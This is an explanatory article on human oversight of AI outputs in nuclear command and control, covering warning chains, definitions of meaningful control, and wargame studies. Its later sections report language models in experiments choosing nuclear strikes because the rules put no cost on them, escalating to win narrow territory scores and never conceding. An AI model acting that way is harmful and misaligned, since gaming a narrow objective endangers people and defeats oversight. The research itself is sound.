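# Human Command Oversight of AI Outputs in Nuclear Weapons Systems

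## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters

Human command oversight of AI outputs means that people in a nuclear chain of command supervise the outputs of AI systems and can reject them. These outputs range from a missile alert to a ranked list of strike options, and the people overseeing them range from an officer on shift in a warning centre to a head of state. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The United States publishes far more than the others about how it would decide to use them, so most of what outsiders know is about the American case.

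The American system for nuclear command, control and communications is known as NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. NC3 must meet two competing demands, which planners call "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order.

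### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

If an intercontinental missile left its silo, the first sign would probably be heat from its exhaust plume, which infrared sensors on Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites would detect within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

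Software processes the incoming data before any person does. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025) that processing units compare the data with preset thresholds, such as a heat signature of a certain strength or a track that follows a ballistic curve, and generate an alert when the data exceed them. Other programs compute each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target. American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree before an alert goes out, though Hays (2026) concedes in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. Human operators then have to judge whether the alert is real. Much of the data goes to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado.

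If a warning cannot be dismissed, a series of conferences begins over secure lines. In the first, participants assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference follows. The last conference is for overseeing the sending of orders. These scripted calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. An intercontinental attack might leave 15 to 30 minutes for the whole process.

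A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and war plans for the president. The options in it come from a library of operations that planners prepared in advance, and STRATCOM can tailor new ones to the crisis. The president alone makes the decision, including when to respond. Hays points out that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or after absorbing the whole attack. The earlier the response, the more it depends on data from sensors and software, because no explosion has yet confirmed the attack.

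To give an order, the president proves his or her identity with codes on a card known as the "biscuit". The command center, working with STRATCOM, turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to launch. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that need their own valid code. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch.

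Information moves up this chain to the president, and once the president decides, an order moves down. The president sees the information only after other people and a good deal of software have shaped it.

### Authority and the machinery that serves it

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though loose uses of the term "nuclear enterprise" blur them. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through an established line of command. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that make this possible. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) attributes five functions to NC2 (monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces and managing them), while Cortino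 and Murphy attribute the same five to NC3.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to intelligence imagery, considers the distinction between NC2 and NC3 a critical first step. His argument roughly implies that a promise to have a human authorise any launch concerns NC2, so a state could keep that promise and still use software throughout NC3 whose errors shape what the human believes while deciding.

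Shanahan extends the point to systems outside NC3. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence systems feed or could feed them. A model that labels vehicles in drone footage is not formally part of NC2 or NC3, but its labels may end up in an assessment that reaches the president in a crisis. Shanahan worries that the people deciding would not know AI had played any part. This seems right, and it makes AI outputs harder to supervise, since even a complete inventory of the AI inside NC3 would leave out some of the outputs that reach commanders.

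### Rules, learning and language models

Whether AI is already in NC3 depends heavily on what counts as AI. Computers have processed American warning data since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network began turning radar returns into tracks. The radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System relied on automatic clutter filtering, and by the 1970s software was separating missile plumes from background heat in satellite data. Hays treats these developments as part of the history of automation, while Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call the programs that identify launches in today's warning systems rule-based AI.

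In a rule-based program, engineers write the rule, for example that the program raises an alert if the heat exceeds a set value and the track stays within certain limits. The same input always gives the same output, and an officer who doubts an alert can in principle find out which threshold the data crossed. But the rule covers only the situations its writers thought of.

In machine learning, engineers supply many examples, such as radar tracks labeled "warhead" or "decoy", and a procedure called training adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. Deep learning is machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers, and it handles images, speech and noisy signals far better than handwritten rules do. The output is typically a label or a forecast, often with a score attached.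 The score depends on the training examples, so a model may need retraining when its surroundings change, and it can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

A large language model is a deep network with billions of parameters or more. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions, summarise documents, write plans and, with access to other software, carry out long tasks. Its output is usually prose, which is harder to check than a threshold alert. A staff officer with enough time and access to the original reports can check a summary against them. Otherwise, the officer cannot see what the summary left out and may miss errors, because a false sentence may read as smoothly as a true one.

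### What is in use and what is planned

Public evidence comes mostly from primers that rely heavily on inference from open sources, and from officers' remarks at conferences. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several of these remarks. The evidence suggests roughly the following American uses of AI.

| Task | AI output and who gets it | Rule-based software | Machine learning or language models |
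|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Detection or classification, for warning officers | In use (Saltini and colleagues) | Experiments in missile defence (Hays) |
| Data fusion | A single picture from many sensors, for operators and command centres | In use (Saltini and colleagues) | In use at NORAD (Mishra and Reiner) |
| Summaries | Text, for analysts and staff officers | Little role | In use beside NC3, unconfirmed inside it |
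| Option planning | Courses of action and their consequences, for planners and senior leaders | In use (Saltini and colleagues) | In development (TWZ) |
| Target lists | A new order of priority, for targeting officers | Fixed flight and launch calculations in use | Proposed (Saltini and colleagues) |
| Orders to forces | A formatted message or a choice of route, for communications operators | Message composition in use (Saltini and colleagues) | Routing proposed (TWZ) |
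| Maintenance | Forecast of a failure, for engineers | Monitoring of equipment | Accounts conflict |

The NORAD entry refers to Pathfinder, the best documented case of machine learning close to a nuclear warning. According to Mishra and Reiner, it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be kept in separate systems, so operators can assess threats faster. Public descriptions don't make clear whether Pathfinder is used for ballistic missile warning or mainly for monitoring North American airspace. Only missile warning would put machine learning directly on the path to a presidential decision. Pressure to extend the use of machine learning will probably grow with the number of sensors. Hays describes new constellations of many cheaper satellites whose data vary in quality, and asks how commanders should weigh data from satellites that lack the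 formal nuclear certification SBIRS has.

STRATCOM has been fairly open about its aims for AI in option planning. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he said he wanted these tools to help him answer a presidential request for options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He also denied that STRATCOM had, or would ever have, anything like the war-planning computer in the film *WarGames*. Command centres already have software that quickly lays out options and their consequences. Saltini and colleagues picture the next stage as a program that keeps generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrives. It might produce options that no planner had studied in peacetime.

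Using AI to route messages is still only an idea. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command argued in 2025 that AI should pick the fastest and most secure path from the president to the forces, because signals will run in a hundred directions and a human operator will be unable to tell which are compromised. But an operator who cannot tell which paths are safe is also poorly placed to notice when the software picks a bad one. Hays adds that automatic rerouting could accidentally bypass key decision-makers and so shift authority.

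Mishra and Reiner list predicting equipment failures among the historical uses of AI in NC3, while Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force still spoke in 2025 of what such tools "could" do. Both may be right, for different equipment. The stakes in maintenance are lower in any case, and Hays ranks this use as low risk. He ranks the automatic sorting of information in command centres as medium risk, which looks too low, because a commander cannot question a report that the software has hidden.

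Language models are the hardest AI systems to locate in nuclear decision-making. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Losing the Loop* that GenAI.mil was launched as part of a rapid spread of AI across the US military, so text from such models already circulates near the nuclear chain. Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing tools "often" analyse communications in the NC3 context, but they name no system. In September 2025 Shanahan judged current models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He expected their text to enter such analysis anyway, through assessments that staff prepare for other purposes and planners later use without knowing how they were produced.

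Specialists disagree about whether newer kinds of AI are already being integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration of cutting-edge AI is under way. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures, though he thought its spread through neighbouring systems all but certain. The case for the first view relies on STRATCOM's public enthusiasm and on agreements between AI companies and the government. OpenAI provided its reasoning models to researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and Anthropic took part in a classified evaluation of its Claude model in the nuclear domain. This evidence is weak because the laboratories do research and maintain warheads but do not run the warning centres, and testing what a model knows about nuclear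 matters is very different from installing it in a command post.

In January 2026, Hays found no explicit American policy decision to place AI at the critical decision points. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has since told a STRATCOM symposium that the Pentagon is modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, as Salem reports in *STRATCOM*. He listed these separately, so it is unclear from his remark whether AI and autonomous systems are being integrated into NC3 itself. The safest reading is that rule-based software runs through the whole American chain, machine learning has reached its edges, and whether it contains any language models is not publicly known.

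### Other nuclear-armed states

Saltini and colleagues describe how command arrangements differ outside the United States. Russia, like the United States, has a vast system that dates from the Cold War and links hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, which could let it adopt new technology faster. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under the prime minister, with a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, in day-to-day charge. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, so the loss of one site could matter more. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of its missile submarines, with instructions in case all communication fails. Hays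 found no public evidence of an American equivalent.

None of this reveals much about AI. Shanahan notes that in some of the other eight nuclear-armed states the line between nuclear and ordinary military systems is even more blurred than in the United States, so an outsider who learned of a new AI tool in a Chinese or Russian air defence network, for example, might not be able to tell whether its output reaches the people who decide on nuclear use. Even for the United States, much of the primers' account is inferred from budget papers, contractors' brochures and speeches, and less such material is available for the other eight.

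## What counts as human command oversight

Supervision of AI outputs counts as command oversight only if the people doing it have the authority, time, knowledge and independent evidence to reject an output. One person must have all four, or a small group must have them between them and be able to talk to each other before the output takes effect. A warning officer who suspects that an alert is false but is only allowed to pass it on lacks authority. A president can reject any output, but may not know that software wrote part of the assessment. Evidence is independent if it does not come from the output in question, such as a radar reading that the AI system never processed.

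The absence of an alert also has to count as an output. If a filter scores a sensor reading as noise and drops it, the officer's empty screen amounts to a report that nothing happened, and that report can be wrong.

Most definitions of oversight require less. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence what the system does. The paper treats effectiveness separately. To be effective, the overseer needs causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the action), self-control (the ability to decide on the action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (the wish to reduce the risk). The knowledge need not be perfect. "Pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, do not count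 as causal power.

Authority and time correspond roughly to causal power, and knowledge and evidence to epistemic access. The definition of command oversight assumes self-control and fitting intentions. That assumption is probably safe for a trained officer on an ordinary shift, but less safe for a leader during a war.

Oversight in this sense can take place and still fail, because a commander who has everything needed to reject a bad output may misjudge it. Better training might prevent some of these misjudgments, but it does not help when nobody had the evidence to catch the error.

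Oversight can also happen at different times. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, people watch how a system performs over many cases and then retrain or redesign it. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Debate about nuclear weapons mostly concerns real-time oversight, but a commander who approves a filter's settings in peacetime and regularly reviews a sample of what it has dropped is also overseeing its outputs.

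### Loops and launch authority

A human monopoly on launch authority is the rule that only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons. It excludes systems that would retaliate automatically, but it does not cover the information a person uses to decide whether to give the order. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself, though they have not yet formally renounced one.

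A human is "in the loop" if a system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The phrase "in the loop" comes from debates about conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which concerns weapons that need a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them.

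Both terms describe a person's position in a process, but a person in either position may check nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how people in the loop tend to start rubber-stamping when they have too much to approve, while people on the loop tend to stop paying attention. If the system is an agent that plans and acts over a long task, a person cannot approve every action. Oversight doesn't strictly require a person in the loop, though. An officer on the loop can oversee an automatic sorter of reports by supervising it with the original reports at hand and enough time to stop it.

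Michael Horowitz, writing in War on the Rocks in 2025, would drop the "loop" language. He objects that it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons do not have, and prefers to speak of the human judgment that authorises force before anyone deploys a weapon. This is a fair point about missiles, which nobody can call back, but it is less helpful for AI outputs, because a leader can exercise judgment in good faith based on false information.

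### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that a person understands what a system does, can change what it does, and bears responsibility for it. Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase in debates on autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one. It builds on the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends "the process" to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

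The condition they call tracking is that the system, including the people who operate it, responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. The test is what would happen if things were different. For a missile warning system, it runs roughly as follows:

- if no missiles were in flight, the system would not report any;
- if missiles were in flight, it would report them;
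- if the humans' reasons for acting changed, what the system does would change too.

Tracking has to hold over a wide range of circumstances. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program had learned to detect snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking requires reliability above some reasonable threshold, not perfection, and somebody has to set that threshold.

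Tracing requires that at least a single person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility even though everyone meant well.

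Under the theory, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, still has meaningful human control over it. The theory's authors accept this because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. The theory also does not require anyone to look at a particular output. A system can run unwatched for hours and still be under meaningful human control if it meets the tracking condition and someone suitable answers for it. Command oversight, by contrast, depends on whether somebody could have caught a given error.

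### States do not share these definitions

Governments use several of these terms in official statements without agreeing on what they mean. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), Su, Wan and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found no shared understanding of "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". One country may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop, another a person on the loop, and a third something else. States have also not fully specified which of the actions that inform a nuclear decision must be reserved for humans. Even "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems in China, while the American definition covers a much wider infrastructure.

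The United States promises a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomy in conventional weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, suggests that this difference could complicate norms for platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and finds China's definition of "human control" unclear. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

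American and Chinese experts tried to clarify their vocabulary in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019, and settled on parallel glossaries, one from each side (Brookings, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, 2024). Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side has begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the American terminology does not include the term. The latest formula, which the US Treasury secretary attributed to Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, is that military AI decisions should involve humans, a standard that almost any arrangement would meet (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

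Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, call commitments to human control "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they are accompanied by benchmarks and governance frameworks. This seems too harsh for the commitment to keep launch authority in human hands, because ruling out automatic launch has some value even if the promise leaves some cases unclear. The criticism seems right for AI outputs earlier in the decision chain, because nobody can say what would break the promise without a definition of human control.

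### The argument for oversight as a safeguard

People who recommend human oversight seldom write out why it should make anyone safer. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. AI outputs will sometimes be wrong or unsuitable.
2. A commander can recognise when this has happened.
3. The commander can act on it in time.
4. The commander's judgment then improves the result.

Few people dispute that AI outputs will sometimes be wrong, but the error rate matters, and measuring it requires tests under conditions close to real use. Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train a model. The same shortage limits testing. Unsuitable outputs are even harder to count, because an option can be technically accurate and still be one that no sane government would want. Someone has to judge it against the state's strategy and legal obligations.

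Researchers can test whether commanders recognise bad outputs by giving people who know the job a mixture of right and wrong outputs, unlabelled, and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch. The AI's accuracy score doesn't measure this, however high it is. Sterz and colleagues describe the existing research, mostly from civilian settings, as mixed. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies, and in others have relied on the machine too much or too little. They also repeat a point from critics of oversight, that organisations often adopt AI because it should outperform their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Catching mistakes is probably hardest in sensor processing, where no human could read all the raw data, and easier for a list of options, which an experienced planner can at least read and think about.

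Acting in time requires enough time to refuse and a refusal that changes what happens next. Timed exercises that follow the real procedures would provide evidence of this, as would records of what happened when officers refused. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation, so he wants detailed studies of its influence done beforehand, and disclosure whenever staff have used generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A refusal that changes nothing may also weaken the overseer's sense of responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. Feelings about a simulated crash are indirect evidence about missile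 officers, but they are relevant to tracing, which requires someone who accepts responsibility for the outcome.

The premise that judgment improves the result can fail even when the other three hold, because a commander who is free to reject wrong outputs will also reject some right ones. Supporting this premise requires comparing decisions made with the overseer to the same AI outputs left unchecked. Gaube and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal, synergy, in which human and AI together do better than either alone, but a safeguard only has to do better than the unchecked AI.

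Some invented numbers show how it might not. Suppose a program labels 10,000 vehicles in drone footage and gets 100 wrong. An officer recognises 80 of the errors and corrects 40 of them in time. The same officer overrules 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct labels, which makes 495 new errors. More generally, oversight improves the average result only if

*p × d × t × A > (1 − p) × f × B*

*p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the chance that the commander recognises a wrong one, and *t* is the chance that the commander then acts in time. *A* is the harm each correction avoids, *f* is the chance of overruling a right output, and *B* is the harm each such mistake causes. In the example, the officer's work is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 12 times as much harm as a mistaken correction. As AI improves, *p* falls and the condition gets harder to meet for routine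 outputs.

No country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, so every warning of one since then has been false, and *p* for those warnings has so far been 1. The harms are also very unequal. Acting on a false warning could start a nuclear war, while a state that doubts a true one might lose its land-based missiles but not its submarines at sea. A state without such submarines, or with a command hub that one strike could destroy, has more to lose by doubting. Even so, the case for oversight looks far stronger for attack warnings than for vehicle labels, provided the commander can recognise a false warning and act on that in time.

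### Four invented cases

The table below applies the definitions to four invented cases. The two "loop" columns show whether a person had to approve, or could stop, what followed from the AI output.

| Case | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human monopoly on launch authority | Meaningful human control | Command oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader approves a strike on a false AI-fused warning | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
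| A filter discards a true alert that nobody sees | No | In name only | Yes | No | No |
| A planning tool offers three options and omits waiting | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| An AI chooses the route of a genuine order | No | In name only | Yes | Yes | Only in advance |

Humans keep their monopoly on launch authority in every case, and in none of them does anyone fully oversee the output when it matters.

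In the case of the false warning, a program merges satellite and radar data into one picture and reports forty incoming missiles with 97 per cent confidence. It has learned to treat a rare reflection as exhaust heat. The radars have detected nothing, but the merged picture does not show this. The leader has six minutes and orders a strike. One error would not prove that tracking had failed, but this program would repeat the error whenever the reflection appeared, much as the classifier reported wolves wherever there was snow. There is no oversight because nobody who could stop the process has independent evidence. If a warning officer had been able to check the separate radar feed and reject the alert, but had passed it on anyway, oversight would have taken place and failed.

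The discarded alert comes from a real launch. A filter meant to cut false alarms scores it as noise, because nothing like this missile appeared in its training data. A supervisor could switch the filter off, so there is formally a person on the loop, but the supervisor sees no reason to. The monopoly on launch authority survives only because nobody launches anything. Tracing may hold too, if the officer who approved the filter knew that it would miss some launches and accepted responsibility for that. Tracking fails, since the filter would discard the alert for every missile of this type. Only systemic oversight, such as testing the filter on unfamiliar missiles, could have helped, however skilled or brave the supervisor was.

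The planning tool is the hardest case to classify. All three of its strike options are feasible and accurately described. The leader and two advisers discuss them for twenty minutes and choose the most limited. But the engineers built the tool to list only strikes, so it fails to track the leader's reasons for waiting, however strong they are. Tracing fails too if the engineers assumed that any leader would think of waiting unprompted, while the leader assumed that the tool had already ruled it out.

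It is unclear whether the group exercised oversight. It had the authority, time and knowledge to reject each option, and waiting is a familiar idea, but nobody examined the list itself. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats meaningful deliberation as a precondition of meaningful control, and cites psychological studies in which the framing of information changed people's decisions. A short list can help. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people classified more accurately when they chose from a few labels that a machine had preselected. In that work, however, the method guaranteed with a known probability that the right label was on the list, and nobody can offer such a guarantee for options in a nuclear crisis.

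In the routing case, the president has given an order and software picks its path through the network in a fraction of a second. An operator could in principle override the choice, but not that quickly. The order arrives intact, and the software would have carried a different order just as well or found another path if an enemy had jammed a relay. The officer who approved the software knows its limits and answers for it. The system is therefore under meaningful human control even though nobody checked this route, and any oversight took place when people tested and approved the software. That is probably enough as long as the route affects only speed, but it would not be if the bypassing that Hays warns of cut out a command post whose staff had a duty to query a suspicious order.

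## Keeping AI outputs consistent with strategy

An AI output is consistent with strategy if acting on it would serve the operation's political purpose, keep escalation limited, preserve deterrence and leave the adversary a way to stop. An option can fail these tests even if it has available weapons, correct flight times and good damage estimates.

Suppose an adversary's troops have seized an ally's border province and the president wants them out. A planning tool proposes a nuclear strike that would very probably destroy the adversary's command bunkers. The strike would not serve the political purpose, because it would kill the people who could order the troops home. It would not keep escalation limited, because the survivors could not tell it from the start of an all-out war. It would weaken deterrence, which works only if the adversary still has something to lose and expects to keep it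 by holding back. It would also leave no way to stop the fighting, because nobody on the other side could accept a ceasefire or pass on the order.

Few options would fail all four tests so clearly, and the tests can conflict. A diplomatic protest limits escalation but may weaken deterrence if the president has publicly promised a military response. Software can resolve such a conflict only if someone has specified how much weight to give each aim, and the government may not have decided that.

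### How a sound calculation produces a bad option

An AI's outputs can conflict with strategy when its objective leaves out something the commander cares about. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine language models to win a game with one round left. Each model advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed country competing for a resource with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. Launching would eliminate Beta without any risk of retaliation, and the prompt put no cost on it. In one version, Alpha already held 55 per cent of the resource to Beta's 10 and was going to win anyway. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 English-language runs of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In one run, GPT-5.2 gave the lack of a modelled cost as one of its reasons for launching.

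The omission in a real planning tool would probably be less obvious. For example, a tool designed to minimise the country's own losses over the next hour would tend to favour striking first, regardless of the consequences the next day.

A model that assumes the adversary is hostile can do similar damage. Suppose analysts estimate a 10 per cent chance that an adversary is planning an attack, and then its mobile missiles leave their garrisons. If a state planning an attack would move its missiles 90 per cent of the time, and a state that only feared one would do so 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. If the program instead assumes that a fearful state would move its missiles only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 50 per cent, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

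In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that language models pick up a bias towards coercion from their training texts. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a war or tolerating defeat. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat only works if the adversary believes it. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the AI companies can easily test it.

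### The wargame experiments

Most of the evidence on language models and nuclear strategy comes from games in which the models make the decisions. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight invented countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. The study compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. It scored each action by severity, from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

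All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to drift into arms races. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training on human feedback, performed worst.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times for each configuration. Players had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of these actions about as often as the experts did, while the same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Where they differed from the experts, the models were sometimes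 more restrained. In the first move, all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI-enabled weapon for automated targeting.

The experiment that drew the most attention came in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

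The scoring gave territory to the side that acted more aggressively, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright. Nine games could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another game of the same scenario,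 Claude began by noting significant gaps in the available intelligence, and held back.

The 95 per cent figure made headlines, for example in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but it is easy to misread. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them, and one tactical strike was enough for the game to count. If every decision had carried an independent 9 per cent chance of such a strike, about 95 per cent of games would have contained one. (This is not entirely reassuring, since a staff in a real crisis might also consult a model dozens of times.)

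The rules also encouraged the models to escalate. A model lost territory whenever it showed restraint and its opponent did not, and no game could end in a negotiated settlement. Threats of strategic attack gained less territory if neither side had yet used a tactical weapon. Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 explained that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that the random accidents in Payne's games could only make an action more severe. These accidents happened 46 times, and they caused two of the three all-out wars by replacing less extreme actions that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

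Payne's tournament is therefore weak evidence about how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. It is better evidence that models will go far in pursuing a narrow objective if the rules reward it, and that their restraint in one setting may not carry over to another.

No exact replication seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, asked each version of each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended one of five responses: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

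The answers were also unstable. They matched across all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

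GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the set-up. The experiments use different units, but the contrast between the results is too large for the units to explain.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Must win; no retaliation and no stated cost | 93 to 100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Loses for good if behind at the deadline | 100% of games |
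| Payne, without a deadline | Has up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommends one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The results of an earlier paper by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), differ even more from the headlines. In its three English-language geopolitical scenarios, the models chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions.

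### How far the evidence carries

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models produce data about language models and little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are right, but this matters less for command oversight, because a commander needs to know how the models behave. A more serious problem is that the experiments used general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it might behave differently from the models they tested.

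Prompts also strongly affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to repeat part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its output less random cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

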